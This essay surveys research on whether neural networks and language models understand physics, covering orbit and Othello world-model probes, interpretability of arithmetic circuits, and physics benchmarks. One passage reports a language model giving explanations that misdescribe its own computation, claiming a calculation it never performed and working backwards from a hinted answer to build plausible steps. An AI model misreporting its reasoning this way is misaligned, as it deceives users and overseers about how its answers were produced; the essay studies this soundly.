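Vafa and colleagues wanted to know if the transformer had a world model, an internal representation of the states and laws that generate its data. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a planet and its star consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity, which determine where the planet goes next. The researchers gave the network a little new information and observed how it extrapolated, rather than looking for these quantities inside it. Many rules can fit a few data points, and the kind a learning system tends to infer is its inductive bias, so they call their test an inductive bias probe.

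A simplified version of one of their own cases shows how it works. A counter starts on the leftmost of three squares, and the model sees only its moves, L for left and R for right. The counter is on the second square after R, and again after RRL. Both RR and RRLR take it to the third square. The experimenters give each square a label, 0 or 1, at random. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, here a few sequences with their labels. Finally, the model predicts the labels of other sequences. The experimenters repeat this with many random labellings, starting from the original model each time, and calculate two scores:

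- respecting state = P(same prediction | same square)
- distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different squares)

Two random labels agree half the time, so the scores need rescaling to make 1 the best possible value. Suppose a model's labels depend only on the last letter of each sequence. It always gives RR and RRLR the same label, but it does so for R and RRL only half the time, although they end on the same square. Its average agreement is 75%, halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so it scores 0.5 on respecting state. The table compares it with three other invented models.

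| What the model goes by | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|
| The square | 1 | 1 |
| The last letter | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nothing, and it always gives the same label | 1 | 0 |
| Chance | 0 | 1 |

For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues used a version of the probe for continuous quantities. They made 100 small datasets and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the transformer on each to predict a weighted sum of the planet's position, velocity and the other parts of its state. They compared the results with those of an "oracle" that did the same task with direct access to the state. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

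### Five false laws of gravitation

The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict forces, giving it 1% of the true forces on the planets of our solar system. It predicted the rest poorly.

Next, the researchers tested how well the model predicted the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems. The force can't be worked out from the orbits alone, because a light planet and a heavier one follow nearly the same orbit around a much heavier star. They therefore gave the model two known forces from every test system. With the inverse-square law, one would be enough. For example, if the force is 8 units at some distance, it is 2 units at twice that distance.

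The researchers then used symbolic regression, in which a computer program searches for a short formula that fits the model's predictions. They ran it on five samples, which they call galaxies. In the table, m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ is the star's mass and r is the distance between them.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
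| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

In three of the five formulas, the force doesn't depend on distance. When the program worked from an oracle's predictions, it found the correct law every time. This shows that the task was feasible for a solver that knew the state, but the comparison is a little unfair because the oracle, unlike the transformer, received the masses.

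Vafa and colleagues probably read too much into the formulas when they write that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. All five samples were drawn at random from the predictions of the same fine-tuned model. If the model had followed one short law, the program should have found roughly the same formula each time, so it is more likely that no short formula fitted well. The sines and cosines also appear partly because the program could combine only a few functions.

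Repeating the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both visibly move, produced the force law m₁/eʳ. This force does weaken with distance, but much too fast. Increasing the distance from 5 units to 10 would divide it by about 148, instead of by four as in Newton's law.

### Othello boards and language models

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on an 8-by-8 board, and a move can flip the opponent's pieces. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on records of 20 million games that listed only the squares played. The transformer's preferred next move was legal 99.9% of the time, but after fine-tuning it scored only 0.70 on respecting state and 0.62 on distinguishing it. An untrained transformer given the same fine-tuning scored 0.71 and 0.84.

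The trained transformer tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. The researchers also fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, and it often produced one with some pieces wrong but exactly the right legal moves. The network was originally trained only to predict moves, and it seems to have kept track of about as much of the board as that required.

After fine-tuning to predict which colour had more pieces, the transformer already trained on Othello was right 96% of the time, and the untrained one 75%. Other researchers had already recovered the state of the board from the internal activity of Othello networks. Vafa and colleagues reply that many things may be recoverable from a network's activity, including some that the network doesn't use.

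*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) also reports a small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, language models whose training data certainly covered Newton's law. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. The instructions said that the planet was orbiting the sun, but described the forces only as "outcomes". Most of the results were poor. According to an earlier version of the paper, the formula that best fit the answers of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the force proportional to the planet's mass alone, and the best fit for Claude Sonnet 4 was 1/(m₂ − 0.50).

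One of the problems shows what the models missed. The planet starts about 27.0 units from the sun and ends about 25.6 units away. Multiplying an early outcome, 2.91 × 10⁻⁵, by the squared distance at that point, 728, gives 0.0212. Dividing this by the final squared distance, 656.5, gives 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ for the last outcome. Anyone who guessed that the outcomes were gravitational forces could have filled in the whole list this way.

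But the force in this problem changes by only about 11% from start to finish, so a formula that leaves out distance can fit data like these fairly well. Five systems is also a very small sample. The test mostly measures whether a model recognises an unnamed quantity as a force, not whether it knows the law.

### Ellipses instead of forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit model had failed, and first suspected its tokens. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are adjacent, but a network starts with an unrelated list of random numbers for each and has to learn from the data that they are neighbours. They examined the trained model from the original study with a linear probe, a simple linear formula fitted to a network's internal values to see if a quantity can be read from them. The best formula recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86.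 A circular orbit plotted from the recovered coordinates broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A model that represents positions this poorly will have trouble computing the distances on which the force depends.

In smaller experiments, the shortfall from a perfect map followed a simple pattern:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins makes the shortfall about 2.5 times as large, and it takes slightly more than twice the data to make up for it. Fewer bins give a better map, but they also make the predicted positions coarser.

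Liu and colleagues therefore gave their next models the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Small errors build up when a model continues an orbit from its own predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. During training, the model is given only correct positions, so it never learns to recover from mistakes. Adding some random noise to the training positions largely fixed this. With the right amount of noise, models that used plain numbers predicted better than those that used tokens, whatever the amount of data.

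Even then, Newton's law did not appear until the researchers also limited how many past positions the model could use. To see why this might matter, write **r** for the planet's position relative to the sun, r for its distance and Δt for the time between observations. Then, approximately,

**r**(next) = 2**r**(now) − **r**(previous) − Δt² · GM**r**(now)/r³.

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the sun's pull. G is the gravitational constant and M is the sun's mass. Liu and colleagues used GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 is now at (1, 0) and was previously at (0.9801, −0.1987). In a straight line, it would move next to (1.0199, 0.1987). The sun's pull shifts this inwards by 0.04, to (0.9799, 0.1987), which is very close to the true position, (0.9801, 0.1987).

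Kepler's geometry offers another method. If the sun is at the origin, every point (x, y) on the ellipse satisfies

r = p − qx − sy,

where p, q and s stay the same all the way round. Three positions are enough to find them, and the rest of the ellipse follows without any mention of force.

The table gives R² values for how well linear probes could read the quantities used in each method from models that saw either two or 100 past positions.

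| Positions the model can use | Force | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model with the longer memory also predicted future positions more accurately. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Two slightly wrong positions give a poor estimate of a planet's velocity, whereas the errors in 100 positions partly cancel out. A tester who chose between the models by accuracy would therefore have chosen the one that relied on Kepler's ellipses, even though that theory is shallower. Kepler's laws describe a single planet's path round its star, but they don't explain why the path is an ellipse or what it would be under another force.

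Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, argues that the ellipse is a perfectly good world model for this task. People can predict where a ball will land without knowing Newton's equations, and several theories can fit the same facts until someone collects more varied ones. This seems right, and it means that an examiner can't infer which theory a model has learned from its success at predicting orbits. Other questions could help distinguish the theories. For example, if a spacecraft on an elliptical orbit briefly fires its engine, a model that works from the last two positions should find the new orbit almost at once, but one that fits a single ellipse to the last 100 should make errors until the old positions have dropped out of its memory. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model of the underlying mechanism will cope with situations far outside its training. *Where Structure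 Enters a World Model* (2026) describes a related test that uses pairs of simulated planetary systems differing in a single parameter.

The experiment is less impressive as an example of a machine discovering Newton's law. The researchers limited the model to two positions because they already knew that two are enough in Newtonian mechanics. A model can hardly predict accurately from two positions without computing the sun's pull or something equivalent, so it isn't surprising that a probe can read the force. The sun's mass was also the same in every orbit. In the original study, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest. A model can't determine a star's mass from two positions, so it would have needed at least a third to predict those orbits reliably.

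Whether a model needs such help may depend on the system. IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, describes work at MIT in which small transformers trained on the paths of harmonic oscillators appeared to use the same mathematical method that physicists use.

### Probes against fine-tuning

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) challenge the original study more directly in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, arguing that fine-tuning damaged the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment and fitted a linear probe to the network without changing the network itself. On 50 sets of orbits from outside the range of the training data, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. The correlation was 0.45 for a probe fitted directly to the raw positions, so the network had made the force easier to estimate. After full fine-tuning,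 the correlation for the probe on the network was 0.05. The planet's speed and distance had become harder to read from the network, but the masses had not.

Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This could well explain the poor results for our solar system, which has only one star. It explains the five false laws less convincingly, because Vafa and colleagues say they varied the stars' masses in that experiment.

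Testing a model by fine-tuning it can also overstate what it had already learned. Internò and colleagues tested networks on simulated supernovas, which none of them predicted well. Linear probes recovered almost no information about the energy from the networks, but a fine-tuned network estimated it with a correlation of 0.71. The network had presumably learned about the energy during fine-tuning.

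These are good reasons to distrust fine-tuning, but the probe results are weaker evidence for Newton's law than they may seem. A correlation of 0.91 leaves about 17% of the variation in the force unexplained. Symbolic regression on the probe's estimates produced several formulas. Internò and colleagues consider the best one to be 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term. In the simplest one, 1/(1/r + 1.16), the force grows with distance.

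A probe also can't show that a network uses what the probe finds. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, demonstrate this with a simulated pole on a moving cart. They gave a model a perfect record of the current state and then added noise to its predictions of the next one. The probes still recovered the state perfectly, although the predictions were wrong and the model controlled the cart less well. Fine-tuning comes closer to testing use, because the model has to apply what it has learned to a new task, but it also changes the model. The two methods test different things, and the orbit model may have contained a rough trace of the force without tending to rely on it.

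The same researchers also found good scores without a good theory among AI agents that learn to control simple devices, such as a pendulum or a cart, partly by predicting what will happen next. Some agents that learned from images did the task well even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. When one kind of agent had to plan using only these predictions, its performance on the pendulum and the cart fell sharply, because other learned parts of the agent had been making up for the bad predictions.

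### From orbits to language models

The orbit models are tiny by current standards and were trained on no text about physics, whereas language models can state Newton's law, derive Kepler's laws from it and explain both. A small network's failure to infer the law from positions therefore doesn't show that a language model lacks it. The orbit results are still a reason for caution about language models' scores, because even an R² above 0.9999 was compatible with having no usable concept of force, in a case where the researchers controlled all the training data.

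Models that generate video are an intermediate case, because they are much larger but still learn mostly from how things move. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) concludes that they learn physical laws to varying degrees, and that a model may have learned a law even when its video is wrong. *FoLaSim* (2026) tested models on simulated mechanisms that could look different but obey the same law, or look the same but obey different laws. The four ready-made video models it tested did not adjust when the law changed, and relied more on examples that looked like the case in question. The novices in Chi and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when they sorted physics problems by the objects in them.

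The same study found that models became more sensitive to the law if their training data included mechanisms that looked alike but obeyed different laws. Liu also recommends more varied training, because ellipses don't help predict chaotic motion. But nearly all textbook orbit exercises use the inverse-square law, so a solver can do very well on them without learning which of its results depend on that law.

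## What the networks compute inside

Two networks can get the same exam marks even if one has learned a method that covers every case and the other's method fails on a rare one. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) gives an example from five-digit addition. In 55,555 + 44,445 = 100,000, a carry runs through all five columns. Fewer than one sum in 20,000 requires this, so a network that failed only on such sums would still get full marks on at least 95% of tests with 1,000 random sums. Someone who could read the network's procedure would see the gap without guessing which sum to test.

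### Reading a network and interfering with it

A network consists of layers of neurons, and each neuron outputs a number that depends on the numbers from earlier layers. These numbers are unlabeled. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to infer from them what procedure a network has learned.

A linear probe, like those used on the orbit models, can show that a quantity is readable from a network's activity. To find out whether the network uses that quantity, researchers have to change the activity and see how the answer changes. In ablation, they set the activity of some neurons to zero or to its average value. In patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy the activity at one place from one run into the other. If copying activity from "21 + 17 =" into the run on "226 − 68 =" makes the answer 158 less likely and 38 more likely, that part of the network helps to produce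 the answer.

Such interference partly answers the doubt that Vafa and colleagues raised about probes of Othello networks. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how two teams edited the network's internal record of the board, for instance by turning a black disc white. The network then chose moves that were legal only on the edited board, so it was using the record. It seemed to rely on the record less towards the end of a game, perhaps because simpler shortcuts were enough.

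### Adding on a circle

The clearest example of a complete procedure comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. A clock does the same with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock it is two o'clock. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113²) possible pairs. It received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no indication that 5 comes after 4.

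The network soon got all the training pairs right but still did badly on other pairs, as it would if it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles using two identities from school trigonometry:

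cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers and w is the angle for one step. On a 12-hour clock, one step is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for 270°, and −0.866 and 0.5 for 150°. The identities then give

cosine of the sum = 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sine of the sum = (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866.

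The angle with this cosine and sine is 60°, which is two o'clock. The procedure needs no separate step to subtract 12, because angles repeat after a full turn.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. On a single circle of 113 steps, the correct answer would score 1 and the candidates on either side of it 0.998. The network widens this gap by using five circles at once, on which one step is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

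The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else improved them. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's main layer with short trigonometric formulas did not change its accuracy.

They could then follow the procedure as it formed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, the trigonometric method developed, but accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. The memorised answers then faded, and this accuracy rose sharply. The training included a penalty on large weights (the network's adjustable values), and the trigonometric method needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Without this penalty or something like it, the network kept relying on memorised answers.

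For almost all of this time, the network scored perfectly on the pairs it had been trained on. It went from remembering sums to calculating them, and no test on those pairs could have detected the change.

Even so, the network can do very little. Someone who understands addition modulo 113 can also add modulo 114, but this network cannot take that question as input. It has a correct general method but lacks the part of structural grasp that involves knowing what would change if a premise changed.

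### When a method looks like a mess

Related networks use similar methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image-generating network to add modulo a prime, with pictures standing for the numbers. This network also memorised first, then used the same trigonometric identities. However, the same task doesn't always lead to the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier work in which changing the training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms.

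Multiplication seemed harder to interpret. Networks that had learned to multiply modulo a prime appeared to use all frequencies at once, and researchers suspected a less orderly procedure than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that they had been looking at the network in the wrong coordinates. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

3⁰ = 1, 3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4, 3⁵ = 5.

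In arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 7, 4 equals 3⁴ and 5 equals 3⁵, so one can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁹. The powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ equals 3³, which is 6, the same remainder that 20 leaves. The network multiplies by adding exponents on a circle. When the researchers sorted the numbers by exponent instead of by size, they found a few clean frequencies in what had looked like a mess. So when researchers find no principle inside a network, there may still be one they haven't looked for.

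### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from the same text as everything else. The best-known study of how they do arithmetic, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), found a much less tidy method. It examined four models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, as they completed sums such as "226 − 68 =". The models had to answer without written working.

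The researchers used patching to find which parts of the network the arithmetic depended on. A few components copied the numbers and the operation to the end of the sum, and neurons in the middle and later layers produced the answer there. In the eight-billion-parameter model they studied most closely, 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough to get sums right.

Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to things like whether the first number was even. None of these rules gives the answer alone, but together they can. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another those from 140 to 165, and a third those ending in 8. Only 158 satisfies all three.

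Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on the sums that rule applied to, and by less on other sums. On average, more rule-following neurons applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But in total, those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support on the sums it got wrong.

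They call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and place it between a general algorithm and memorisation. It resembles the "bag of tricks" that Block thought a practical machine might use instead of his lookup table. A solver like this can get nearly all small sums right, yet nothing in it defines addition.

The study's design limits how far its result extends. Each number up to a certain size, 1,000 in one of the models, is encoded as a single token, so the models don't receive the separate digits that schoolbook addition works on. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that processes digits one at a time might work differently, and that they chose which kinds of rule to look for. The models they studied also date from 2024 or earlier. A reasoning model today can write out a long sum column by column. Much of the procedure is then in the text, and the network only has to compute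 each small step correctly.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more orderly process in three mid-sized models. They found that the models represent numbers as points on a helix, which combines a straight line that can record a number's size with a circle that can record its place in a repeating cycle, such as the last digit. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices, much as Nanda's network adds angles.

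Both accounts could be partly right, since a neuron that responds to a number's position on a circle would appear to follow a rule about last digits. Nikankin and colleagues similarly say that earlier evidence for circular representations captures only part of the mechanism.

### A correct explanation of a different method

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. The researchers found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum (about 92, according to Beckmann and Queloz), and the other computes the last digit, 5. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

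The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the schoolbook method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

The explanation correctly describes how to add 36 and 59, but not how the model added them. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but that it had to learn to calculate sums internally without such a guide. The model may still understand carrying, and it could presumably use the method in writing. But an explanation given after an answer is poor evidence of how a solver solved the exercise, even though it is good evidence of what the solver can explain.

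This weakens tests that rely on explanations, such as the one based on Hills's account and the teaching test of Krenn and colleagues. A language model's training text contains correct explanations of almost every textbook method, so the model can usually explain a method correctly whether or not it used that method.

The steps a model writes before its answer are a better guide, because the answer can depend on them, but they can also mislead. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see the model computing the square root of 64 internally, as its written steps implied. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. Given a hint about the final answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that would lead there. A marker might find all three equally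 convincing.

People can't reliably describe their own methods either. An adult who adds 36 and 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1 may well describe carrying when a child asks how it is done. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives the example of a physicist who catches a ball but couldn't describe the model of its path that her brain uses. We don't take this as proof that she doesn't understand mechanics. Teachers often treat a student's explanation as a record of how the student got the answer, but they can't rely on it for that.

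### Three tiers and a patchwork

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to sort understanding into three tiers, each tied to something researchers can look for inside a network.

The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, in which different descriptions of a thing activate the same internal feature. Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in many languages. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its own physical form was, the model answered that it was the bridge.

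The next level, "state-of-the-world" understanding, connects such features into facts and, in some cases, keeps them up to date. Their main example is the Othello network's record of the board. The highest level is principled understanding, in which a compact procedure generates a class of facts that the system would otherwise have to store one by one. Their example is Nanda's modular addition network.

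Beckmann and Queloz argue that this network meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding, citing Hills, Khalifa, Strevens and Wilkenfeld. This seems right for Wilkenfeld's conditions, since the network replaced a long table with a short procedure. It is hard to accept for Hills's, which include being able to follow someone else's explanation and to give one. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that the network's understanding is "crystallized", meaning that training fixed it and the network can't adapt to a new kind of problem. Even a change of modulus is a new kind of problem for this network.

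They are more cautious about ordinary language models. They describe a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from verbatim memory to general procedures, which mostly work in parallel and contribute to the same answer. Some of the evidence comes from a study that removed the weights a model used only in special cases. The model lost much of its ability to recite text and recall facts but kept most of its ability to reason logically.

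Other parts of a model can also override a correct procedure. Researchers found a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument correctly, but other parts of the model respond to whether the argument sounds plausible. As a result, the model is less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises are absurd, such as "All apples are vegetations". Similarly, a physics solver could contain the right law but sometimes have it overridden by a memory of a similar exercise, so finding the law inside the solver would not be enough to predict its answers.

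### Memorisation as the zero point

Freeborn offers a definition instead of tiers. On his account, a system understands a property of something to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- It contains an adequate internal model of some aspect of that thing.
- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Stable links connect the parts of the model to what they stand for.
- The system itself can use the model to work out facts about the property, at least approximately.

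Memorisation is the limiting case, where understanding is zero. Freeborn identifies it by how much the stored description grows as the problem gets larger. A table of sums modulo 113 has 12,769 answers of nearly seven bits each, or about 87,000 bits in all. Doubling the modulus would more than quadruple the table's size, but the instructions for adding on a circle would hardly get longer. Most systems fall between these extremes, and Freeborn expects a network closer to using the rule to keep answering correctly when irrelevant details change. He repeated the modular addition experiment with a slightly different network, trained on 60% of the pairs, and it also moved from memorising to a compact method.

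Under the fourth condition, if researchers can calculate the force from an orbit model's internal activity but the model never does so itself, their calculation doesn't count towards the model's understanding. Freeborn says that probes trained afterwards can be evidence that a model carries some information, but not that the model can derive anything from that information.

The condition is hard to apply, even for Freeborn. He trained a network on numbers describing the space in and around a doughnut shape, and the surface it learned had exactly one hole, the correct number. He concludes that the system understands this property. But a separate program extracted the surface from the network so that the holes could be counted. Freeborn treats this program as part of the system in one place and calls it a tool of the human investigator in another, in which case the network itself never worked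 out the number of holes.

He concludes overall that networks often have real but "fractured" understanding, with many locally reliable pieces in place of a few general principles. He leaves language models for separate treatment, because one would first have to ask whether they understand language and then whether that gives them any understanding of the world.

### What inspection can miss

Probes can mislead even about what information a network contains. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they can score highly on control tasks with random labels. A layer of a large network produces many numbers, and a probe with a coefficient for each one can fit patterns the network never formed. Comparing a probe's score with its score on random labels helps, and so does interfering with the network.

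The choice of labels causes another problem. *Sparse probes and murky physics* (2026), a study of a large network trained on the behaviour of fluids and other continuous materials, warns that many methods start from concepts the researchers chose. This makes it hard to tell whether the network formed a structure or the researchers imposed it. *LAWFUL* (2026) proposes judging a network by comparing its internal computation with a known physical law, rather than by its accuracy. This gives researchers an independent standard, but they could still fail to recognise a correct method, as happened with multiplication.

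Scale is the most serious obstacle. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short, simple prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. The missing cosine calculation might therefore have been in the part that the researchers couldn't see. In 2025, they needed a few hours to make sense of the computation for a prompt of a few dozen words. A reasoning model may write thousands of words on one physics problem, and most of the procedures that researchers have traced in detail are for tasks about as hard as adding two numbers.

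There is also no agreed point at which a collection of heuristics becomes a principle. Nanda's network is itself a small collection, because none of its five circles clearly separates the right answer from all the others, and the network has to add up their scores. Claude also got 95 by combining a rough size with a last digit. Nanda's network still looks more principled because one pair of identities governs all five circles and covers every possible pair of numbers. Freeborn's idea about length suggests measuring the difference by counting how many new rules a system needs as the exercises become more varied. Doing this for a language model would require a fairly complete list of the model's rules, which nobody has.

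Even a partial list of what a network computes is useful to an examiner. If researchers found that a network always used an exponent of 2 in the force law when computing orbits, the examiner would know to set a problem with a 1/r³ force.

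## Research problems and the rediscovery of known theories

Unlike a textbook exercise, a research problem has no chapter to suggest a method. The physicist has to work out which theory applies and which approximations are safe, so knowing standard methods helps only if the physicist can choose among them. Since early 2025, physicists have written several benchmarks to test whether AI systems can make these choices.

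### A problem without a chapter

*CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025) contains 50 original problems in condensed matter theory, the study of how huge numbers of interacting particles behave together. Researchers in the field wrote the problems, which they intended to be ones a strong graduate student should get right.

One of the problems is about a flat grid of triangles with a small magnet at every corner, free to point in any direction in space. Neighbours along one set of parallel lines interact with strength J, and those along the other two sets with a smaller strength J′. In one version, the interaction favours neighbours pointing the same way, and in the other it favours them pointing in opposite ways. The task is to find, for each version, how many kinds of wave can pass through the magnets with almost no energy.

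Such waves exist because turning all the magnets together takes no energy, so turning them by slightly different amounts from place to place takes very little. If neighbouring magnets have lower energy when aligned, they all point the same way, say up. Turning them about the vertical axis changes nothing, so only two rotations matter, both tilts. Magnets wobble like spinning tops, so a tilt in one direction becomes a tilt in the other, and the two tilts make a single wave. In the usual textbook case where neighbours have lower energy when they point in opposite directions, the magnets alternate between up and down, and the two tilts make two waves. A solver who takes both results from the chapter on magnetism will answer 1 and 2.

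The right answer is 1 and 3. Three magnets on a triangle can't all point in opposite directions, so they settle for a compromise, a spiral. If θ is the angle between neighbours on the weaker bonds, neighbours on the stronger ones differ by 2θ, and the energy per magnet is proportional to

J cos 2θ + 2J′ cos θ.

This is lowest when cos θ = −J′/(2J). If J′ is half of J, θ is about 104°. The magnets now point in many directions within a plane, so turning them about any axis changes the pattern, and all three rotations produce a wave.

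Every step is in some textbook. The hard part is noticing that the triangles change the resting pattern. A solver who misses this can make no mistake in counting the waves and still get the wrong answer. A solver could also guess the right answer, since it is only two small numbers.

GPT-5 solved 30% of the 50 problems, and the average for 17 models was 11.4%. All 17 models failed the same 18 problems. Some wrong answers broke basic symmetries of the system, which a physicist would check first. The average was low partly because the researchers revised their problems against GPT-4o and three Gemini models, and sent a problem on for acceptance once all the available models had failed it. Ansari and colleagues, physicists at Yale, later audited the benchmark. They kept 49 of the problems and had to fix 29 of those. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61% before the repairs and 87% after them.

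### From homework to a step in a paper

*Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) arranges 57 problems by difficulty, which makes it easier to see the level at which models start to fail. Eight are easy undergraduate problems, 13 undergraduate, 11 easy graduate, 14 graduate and 11 research. A research problem in TPBench is a single nontrivial step in a publishable paper.

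Newer models quickly solved harder problems on this scale. GPT-4o, from May 2024, solved almost nothing above undergraduate level. That September, o1-preview solved many of the easy graduate problems. By January 2025, o3-mini solved about half of the harder graduate problems and a few of the research ones, though it generally failed on problems that needed a long mathematical argument. Many of the failures were algebra mistakes, but encouraging models to check their work with short programs barely helped.

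Chung and colleagues also describe how physicists often leave the range in which a formula holds unstated, because other physicists know it, which makes theoretical physics hard to learn from worked solutions. Physicists also know that some real effects are exactly zero at every order of perturbation theory. For example, the potential of the oscillator with a λx³ term has no lower bound on one side, so the particle eventually escapes, at a rate roughly proportional to e^(−c/λ²), where c is a positive constant. Every term in the expansion of this function in powers of λ is zero, so a solver could calculate corrections to the energy levels to any order without finding any sign of the escape.

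### CritPt and its scores

The best-known of these benchmarks is CritPt, which Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) describe in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*. More than 50 physicists from about 30 institutions wrote its 71 "challenges" and also split them into 190 smaller tasks. Zhu, Tian and colleagues compare a challenge to the warm-up project a supervisor might give a new graduate student.

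The physicists built the problems from their own research. Some change a published result, some apply a known method to a system where it needs adapting, and others ask for a step that a paper left out. They published the solution to one challenge and kept the other 70 private. They chose quantities with awkward values, such as long decimals or large whole numbers, because physics answers are often 0, ½ or π. When they couldn't avoid a yes-or-no question, they asked several related ones and gave credit only if all the answers were right. Programs mark the final answers, within error margins that the physicists set.

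In the original study, GPT-5 averaged 5.7% on the full challenges, and 12.6% when it could run code and search the web. Scores were lower when a model had to be right in at least four of five attempts. In the first independent results, which The Decoder reported in late 2025, Artificial Analysis measured 9.1% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 4.9% for GPT-5.1.

Scores since then depend heavily on which version of the test people use and how they mark it.

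| Test | Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 9.1 |
| Original, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 |
| Original, latest | Claude Fable 5.2 | 35.7 |
| Yale marking, 56 original problems | GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.6 |
| Yale marking, 54 problems after repairs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.5 |
| Revised version, hardest 40 problems | GPT-6 Astra | 72 |

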